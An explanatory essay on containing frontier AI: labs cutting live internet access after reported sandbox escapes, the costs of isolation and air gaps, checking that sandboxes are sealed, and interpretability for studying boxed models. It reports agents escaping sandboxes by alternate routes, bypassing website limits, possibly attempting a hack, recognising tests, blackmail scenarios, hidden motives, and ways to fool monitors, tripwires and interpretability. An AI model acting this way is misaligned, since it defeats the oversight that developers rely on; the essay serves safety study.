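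The September escape led OpenAI to make a more basic change. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes "building an offline world" for training and evaluation. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that the company's most advanced models now use a stored copy of the web during training. OpenAI intends to keep this restriction until it has stronger security. When it told its strongest models to try to break the new containment, they found real weaknesses, and the company responded with patches and better detection. KSL adds that METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety groups, also found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

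In October, Anthropic similarly cut live web access for its internal evaluations. It did so because Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions, both in tests and when staff used it, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that the cut will last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents. Anthropic had already moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, frozen the configuration of some training environments and paused non-essential training, according to 北京商报.

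These changes partly contradict Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote that developers would not box their AIs. Two leading companies now accept delays to restrict models they are still developing. But the prediction has held up well for released models, because customers' agents still browse the web.

### What kind of isolation is this?

The new isolation applies during only part of a model's development and use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxes during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and further safeguards when customers do. The company can impose the strictest limits during research because a model doesn't have to do anything for customers while it is still being trained. The argument that a sealed AI is useless is therefore weakest at this stage. But the company later takes the trained model out of the sandbox and connects it to the outside world, so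 isolation only delays that contact.

A stored copy of the web also lets an AI read pages without sending requests to outside servers. On the live web, the AI has to request each page, and each request is itself a message because it reveals which page the AI wanted.

The arrangement is still far from an air gap. Kitson reports that, according to OpenAI, complete isolation isn't currently feasible because some of its monitoring and testing needs outside connections. Even an air gap would not stop several of the leaks described earlier.

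| What can cross the boundary | Without live internet access | With an air gap |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to live websites | No, unless a flaw leaves a route open | No |
| Network traffic for monitoring and testing | Yes | No |
| Answers and logs that staff read | Yes | Yes |
| Human writing that teaches the AI about the world | Yes | Yes, unless developers restrict the training data |
| Electricity use, heat and visible scale | Yes | Yes |
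| Saved weights | Yes, on release | Yes, if the company releases the model |

The companies are trying to stop a model from acting on outside systems, but not to hide its existence, and a stored copy of the web gives it an enormous amount of information about people. This is a limited kind of outward sealing, with almost no inward sealing.

### What isolation costs

The most visible drawback is delay. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, a third of the period between 20 July and 1 October, although the first covered only some of its training. OpenAI says that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In mid-August, a significant number of runs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research given priority, and the largest planned training run was on hold. The run in which the September escape happened will not restart,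 according to 北京商报, so much of the computation used for it was probably wasted.

Isolation also takes computing power. OpenAI supplements its sandbox with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. It estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation being monitored. OpenAI also tested the sandbox by having models try to break its containment, which used hundreds of billions of tokens, the length of more than a million novels.

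Isolation can also reduce the quality of the research. A model that trains on a stored copy of the web gets no practice with current news or with real websites that respond to what it does. An evaluation may need such websites, for example to test whether an agent will submit a form that it shouldn't. Developers can build imitation websites, but this takes work, and a model may recognise an imitation as a test.

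Anthropic was worried when its models attacked real systems after testers had told them that everything around them was simulated. Training a model entirely on an imitation internet, where nothing has consequences, could make that mistake more likely. Nobody has shown that this happens, but it is a reason to test a model's behaviour again when it first gets live access.

### The case for a full air gap

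Some security experts think removing internet access through software isn't enough. After the Hugging Face attack, Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, told Alspach that sandboxes were no longer adequate for such models. Sidhu expects agents to look for a flaw in each layer of protection so they can reach the next, and wants a "true air gap", in which the model would run on dedicated machines with no physical connection to the internet or other computer systems. Andrew Scott of Todyl, which sells security software, said developers should "definitely" consider this, and asked whether the industry needs to slow down.

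Both work for companies that profit from security spending, but the September escape supports their case. They spoke in July, and OpenAI's improved network controls still had a gap two months later. Designers of software controls must anticipate every route that traffic could take, whereas removing a network cable stops all traffic over it, including traffic they didn't anticipate.

The main argument against air gaps is their cost, which depends on what the developer is doing. Yudkowsky and Soares note that most companies train their models on online cloud services, so an air gap for training would mean disconnecting a large part of a data centre and the systems that monitor the training. Testing a finished model can take far less equipment. Rahman and Tajdari ran a very large model on no more than eight GPUs, which would fit in one locked room with a computer to monitor them. An air gap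 is therefore most practical for cybersecurity tests, in which the model tries to break into computer systems and often runs without its usual safeguards.

An air-gapped system would still need checks, because an unplanned connection of the kind Babcock and colleagues warned about would leave it no better isolated than a misconfigured test environment.

### Checking that the box is closed

In the Anthropic incidents, the isolation existed only in the instructions to the model. According to 北京商报, two of the companies whose systems Claude entered noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic found the first three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. A spot check would probably have missed them. If each incident had involved a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including any of the three.

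Checking that a test environment is sealed is much easier than searching for evidence of an escape afterwards. An environment connected to the internet by mistake is connected in every run, whether or not the model uses the connection. Someone who tried to load a public web page from inside before the first run would probably have discovered the problem in a minute.

OpenAI's sandbox would have passed that test in September, because the ordinary route was closed. The agent tried to reach a search engine directly, failed, and then found another route. A tester has to be as persistent and inventive as the model to find a gap like this, which is why OpenAI now uses its strongest models for the job. Even so, passing the test shows only that the sandbox blocks the routes the testers tried.

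Developers also have to test the shutdown mechanism. In September, quick detection did little to shorten the breach because the shutdown failed after the alarm went off.

OpenAI has concluded that isolated environments alone can't contain highly capable models, and it now monitors all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The company says its monitors currently catch every attempt to get around its security, but accepts that stronger models may find unknown weaknesses. The monitors' own records can't confirm this claim, because they don't include attempts the monitors missed. Outside evidence can help check it. In September the research firm Transluce said it had found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on the 19th and 20th, and Kahn could not establish whether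 OpenAI's report of one escape that weekend was complete.

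## Can isolation serve the study of what happens inside an AI?

A sealed AI is of little use to customers, but researchers need far less from it, because they can study it without giving it access to anything else. Some information must still come out, because, as Chalmers argued, a system affects the people who observe it. The researchers' methods determine how much comes out and how far the AI can influence it.

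Interpretability is the study of a neural network's weights and internal activity to find out what the network computes and why. Researchers can examine the weights, record the network's activity on chosen inputs, or change that activity and watch what happens.

### Weights, recordings and interventions

Researchers can examine an AI's weights without running it. They can look for strong connections or compare copies of the model saved at different stages of training. At one byte per parameter, a model with 671 billion parameters gives them about 5.4 trillion bits to examine, and a model that isn't running can't react to what they find. But the numbers are hard to interpret. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies its two inputs by 3 and −3 and adds the results. Researchers can tell from the weights that the unit measures a difference, but they can't directly tell what the two inputs stand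 for, because that depends on all the earlier units that produce them.

To make a recording, researchers choose some inputs, run the network on each and save its activations, the numbers that its units produce along the way. One layer of the chess-playing version of AlphaZero produces 16,384 activations for every position. The move it then plays is one of perhaps thirty legal moves, so naming the move takes only about five bits. In principle, the recording contains nothing new. If W is the weights, x the input and A the activations, a deterministic network computes A = f(W, x), so

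H(A | W, x) = 0.

Someone who has an AI's weights and input can calculate its activations exactly. Recording the activations adds no information, but it makes visible something that was too hard to see in the weights.

A recording can show that a network contains a piece of information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations during a run and see whether the output changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports such a test on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The model was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and its activations suggested that it already planned to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers pushed the activations towards "mouse". With a strong enough push, "mouse" and "house" became the most common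 endings, which is evidence that the model was using the plan. The push worked only about half the time, perhaps because part of the plan was in other layers or at other words.

| Method | Does the AI run? | What it can show | What reaches the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examining stored weights | No | Structure, and changes between versions | As much of the weights as they can interpret |
| Recording activity on fixed inputs | Briefly, on inputs chosen in advance | What information the network contains, and where | Many numbers for each input |
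| Intervening in a running system | Yes, often repeatedly | Which internal activity causes which behaviour | Activations and the AI's output |

Interventions give the AI the most influence over the researchers, because the researchers use its output to choose the next experiment. An AI that runs for long enough could affect the course of the study this way.

### Containers for research

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy wrote their 2017 guidelines for this kind of work. They wanted researchers to use containment while developing AIs that would not need it, such as an AI that learns what people value or one that doesn't resist correction. They describe three levels of containment. Light containment, such as a firewall or a virtual machine, is convenient enough for almost any team. Medium containment adds modest burdens, for example by stopping the AI from accumulating information about its researchers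 between runs. Heavy containment is meant for a superintelligence and includes encrypted computation and data centres in very inaccessible places. Babcock and colleagues expected most developers to reject heavy containment because using it would put them behind their competitors.

Heavy containment is also poorly suited to interpretability. An output channel limited to a few yes-or-no answers can't carry a recording of even one layer's activations, and encrypted computation hides the activations from anyone without the key. Medium containment is a better fit. If researchers reset the AI before each run, every experiment starts from the same state, which they would want for scientific reasons anyway.

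A research container also needs barriers on the inside. Babcock and colleagues want the monitoring software kept where the AI can neither read nor change it. They propose tripwires, monitors that shut the AI down when they detect something suspicious. A technical tripwire might react if the AI changes its own code, and a semantic one if the AI forms a plan to deceive its developers. In 2017 they thought it was too early to design semantic tripwires, because nobody knew what algorithms future AIs would use. OpenAI's detectors, which inspect a model's internal activity at every token, are an early form of the idea. Babcock and colleagues also note that developers may ignore or disable a tripwire that seems to give false alarms.

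### The dissected AI

The online post *Dissected boxed AI* proposes studying a hostile AI without ever switching the whole system on. Researchers could keep the AI to find out what went wrong with it, as laboratories keep smallpox cultures to learn how to prevent disease. They would analyse its code without running it, then divide it into modules too small to think and test each one separately, which the post compares to an autopsy.

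The comparison with smallpox holds in one respect, because a stored virus and stored weights both do nothing until somebody releases them, and both need guarding. But readers pointed out that code is only a small part of a trained network. Most of what matters is in the weights, which people can't simply read. The network's modules may also exchange enormous quantities of numbers, so a module tested alone won't behave normally unless it receives realistic ones. Researchers could run the whole network on fixed inputs, record what each module receives and play it back later. But that would require running the AI at least briefly, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

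Researchers still debate whether neural networks divide into understandable parts. For years, many believed that networks mix unrelated things in the same neuron. A well-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and the essay calls each direction a "pole". Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, researchers on a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by their most generous measure.

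Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), likewise presents neurons as units that people can describe concisely and whose activity they can predict.

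If these results hold up, they remove one obstacle to dissection but don't answer the readers' main objection. A neuron with a clear function still gets its inputs from thousands of others. A harmful aim could also arise from how ordinary parts work together, just as a list of the words in a letter may not show that the letter is a threat.

### Watching a toy world

Another proposal is to let the AI run freely but give it aims that concern only an artificial world. Alex Mennen, who has written on AI alignment, suggests treating the AI and its toy world as a mathematical object that people simulate so they can watch it. Suppose the AI designs bridges in a world with simple mechanics, and engineers copy the good ones. The AI might be able to manipulate the engineers into giving it a bigger computer. But the mathematical world contains neither the engineers nor the computer, so manipulating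 them would not improve the bridges there. An AI that cared only about that world would therefore have no reason to do it.

A critic doubted that people could build a toy world similar enough to the real one for an AI's solutions to transfer. Human designers satisfy many constraints they never state, and an AI in a toy world wouldn't know them. It might design a bridge that stands but is impossible to maintain. Mennen replied that many engineering tasks need no more physics than people already know. This reply addresses the concern about physics better than the one about unstated constraints.

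Making sure the AI has the right aims is harder. During training, an AI that cares about the mathematical world and one that cares about the machine simulating it would do equally well, as long as neither found a way to interfere with the machine, so researchers could not tell them apart by their behaviour. The imaginary AI that escaped from Super Mario Brothers also began with a goal that seemed to concern only a game. Limiting the size of the output channel offers little protection here, because a bridge design is a long message, and researchers would have to look inside the AI to check its aims.

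### Microscope AI

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has described a way to use an AI's knowledge without letting it act, called microscope AI. Developers train a network to make predictions, then use interpretability to find out what it has learned. People apply that knowledge themselves. In the earlier example of the two treatments, they would look for what the AI had learned about the disease and then choose a treatment themselves, rather than ask the AI which one to choose.

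Microscope AI would also help Alice, who had to carry out steps she didn't understand, because people would act only on what they had understood. However, any knowledge beyond human understanding would stay in the network. The developers also have to train the network before they can examine it, so the proposal doesn't make training safe.

The best test of whether people can learn from a network's internals comes from chess. Although AlphaZero never saw a human game, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its activations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked instead for ideas that were new to people, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

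AlphaZero chooses a move by comparing possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues recorded its activations along the continuation it preferred and along worse ones. They then searched for a list of numbers, v, that gave the preferred continuation at least as high a score at every step:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻,

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations in the preferred and the worse continuation, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. With only two activations, suppose that z⁺ = (2, 1) and z⁻ = (1, 3). Then v = (1, 0) gives scores of 2 and 1 and passes, while v = (0, 1) gives 1 and 3 and fails. The search favoured lists that were mostly zeros, and each list it found was a candidate concept.

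The researchers tried to teach each candidate to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and discarded 97.6% of them. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's own games represented them no better than human games did, which left fewer than two in a hundred of the original candidates.

### What the grandmasters learned

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried puzzles that illustrated three or four of the concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and calculations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

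| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles shown in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

All four grandmasters improved. On one concept, a grandmaster missed AlphaZero's plan in all four puzzles before the lesson and found it in two of four afterwards. On another concept, a grandmaster found the right move before the lesson but missed it in a later puzzle. Some of AlphaZero's plans broke the usual rules of good play, such as by advancing pawns in front of its own king, and one player called such a plan "not natural".

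The test was small. Three of the players had 12 puzzles per round and the fourth had 16, so the percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it. The fourth player solved only one more puzzle after the lesson than before. The puzzles also differed between the rounds, and some may have been easier. In the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the researchers wrote that the results "suggest" an improvement, where they had earlier written "show".

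The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who learned from ordinary AlphaZero positions, so nobody knows how much of the benefit came from the concepts and how much from studying a very strong player's moves. The researchers did make that comparison with the weaker network, which learned a concept much faster from positions chosen for that concept than from random ones. The grandmasters never saw the recorded activations, which contained 16,384 numbers per position. The researchers used them only to choose the 24 or 32 different puzzles that each grandmaster saw.

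Even with these limits, the study supports the basic idea of microscope AI. An AI that had never seen human writing, and so was about as closed to outside information as a useful system can be, contained ideas that the best human players could learn from. Chess is a favourable case because people can check an idea by playing it out, whereas an idea about cancer would still need a clinical trial.

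### How far interpretability has come

Language models are much harder to study than AlphaZero. The two best-known industry teams once hoped to fully explain how such networks work, but both have lowered their ambitions. Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that fully describing a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team now favours work that can improve safety within about 6 to 18 months.

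The change is partly due to urgency. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write down before they answer, but newer models can do more of that reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. When developers can no longer learn enough from a model's words, they have to look at its activations.

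Translating activations into text has proved more tractable. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that uses two extra copies of the model. One copy turns an activation into a written explanation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the explanation alone. Training rewards explanations that make the reconstruction accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the result as

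1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activation),

so 0 means that the text is no help and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. Their explanations scored between 0.6 and 0.8, which leaves a good deal that the text doesn't capture.

The method has solved practical problems. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations suggested that the model kept representing the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired questions translated into English with untranslated answers.

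Finding a hidden aim is harder. Anthropic tested this with a model that researchers had trained to have a secret motive, which made it put chocolate in every recipe and ask for tips, among dozens of other oddities. Without access to the training data, an automated auditor that could read the explanations identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time. With other interpretability tools, it succeeded less than 3% of the time. The explanations helped a lot, but the auditor still usually failed, even though it knew there was a motive to find.

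The explanations also contain errors. One described a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring words. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it writes hundreds of tokens for each activation. Other tools are improving. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) made a method for reading concepts from a model's middle layers more reliable. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

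### When a reading misleads

Reading an AI's internals is itself an output channel. If an AI could predict how researchers would read its activations, it might produce activations that give a false impression. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* rejects the common argument that an AI can easily lie in words but can't easily fake its own thoughts, so interpretability is the way to be sure of its aims. Its author used to believe this argument but now calls it an "isolated demand for rigor", because it holds other safety methods to a strict standard that interpretability doesn't meet either.

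A reading of an AI's internals can mislead even without deception. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent signs that its brain was responding to their emotions, because they had made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that many popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. If researchers test each of AlphaZero's 16,384 activations for a link with some idea, and accept a 5% risk of a false positive each time, they should expect about 819 links by chance alone.

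Both problems are smaller if researchers choose their measurements in advance. Suppose they fix 100 inputs and one yes-or-no detector, then destroy everything except the 100 results. The AI can influence at most 100 bits. If they keep only the number of yeses, there are 101 possible results, and the limit falls to log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. A written explanation of 300 tokens, at up to 17 bits per token, could carry about 5,000 bits for a single activation, enough for a persuasive message. Fixed measurements also stop researchers from searching through thousands of results for one that looks interesting. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each finding against explicit alternatives, and a network with random weights is an obvious one to include.

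A fixed measurement limits how much information an AI can pass to researchers, but it doesn't ensure that the information is correct. A deception detector that returns a single bit can still be wrong, and trusting a wrong result could do great harm. The limit also applies to only one round of measurement. If developers keep retraining a model until the detector stops flagging it, they may produce a model that deceives the detector.

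### Models that recognise tests

An AI may behave well in a box because it can tell that it is in one. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, along with something it could use to blackmail that engineer. In some runs, Claude didn't blackmail the engineer and never mentioned being in a test, but the explanations of its activations included the line "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

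Anthropic looked for such signs more widely. They appeared 16% of the time in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, although Claude never mentioned them. They also appeared for 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, but in less than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

Nobody can check these figures directly, because nobody knows what the model believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them indirectly by making some scenarios more realistic. Signs of suspicion became less frequent, as they should if the measurement works. The figures don't show that suspicion changed what Claude did.

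If it did, the effect on a test could be small or very large. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real cases but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a random 26% of tests, researchers will measure a rate of 7.4%, which is close to the real rate. But if it suspects exactly those tests that offer a chance to do serious harm, they may measure zero.

Isolation can make it easier for an AI to recognise a test, because a sealed environment has no live websites, current news or real people. To make the test more realistic, researchers could replay inputs recorded during ordinary use. The AI's first response should be the same as it would be outside, since the input is identical. But a recording can't react to what the AI does, so researchers have to simulate what happens after that response. Real inputs also contain information about the world, so using them weakens inward sealing.

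Researchers could also try to suppress the activity that represents suspicion and see whether the model then behaves differently. In a toy setting, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed Claude's apparent view of which answers would earn a reward, so edits of this general kind are possible. But an edit may change other things too, and the rhyme experiment worked only half the time.

None of this is a problem for AlphaZero, because chess is the same whether or not the system is isolated. It matters most for AI agents, whose behaviour depends on what they believe about their surroundings. An agent's good record in isolation is therefore weak evidence of what it will do once connected.

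### Why a power meter can't replace direct access

Researchers might hope to avoid these difficulties by studying a sealed AI from outside, through its power use. The trouble is that a power meter adds everything together. Suppose a layer has 16,384 units that are each either on or off, and each unit that is on draws the same extra power. A full recording of the layer can hold up to 16,384 bits. The meter shows only how many units are on, which has 16,385 possible values, so a perfect reading supplies at most

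log₂ 16,385 ≈ 14 bits.

If each unit is on half the time, independently of the others, most totals fall close to the middle, so the reading gives only about 8 bits of information. Averaging many readings of the same computation would remove noise from the total without revealing which units were on. A real meter gives even less information about the units because its reading combines many layers and everything else the machine is doing.

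To learn what a model is planning, someone needs to know which units are active and what they respond to. To test the answer, they also need to change the activity, which a meter cannot do.

A meter is more useful as a check on the laboratory itself. It can show that a machine was working hard when its logs recorded it as idle, and if the meter is separate, software that has tampered with the logs can't alter the meter's records. But Babcock and colleagues point out that an AI could still shape the graph of its power use by adjusting its computation.
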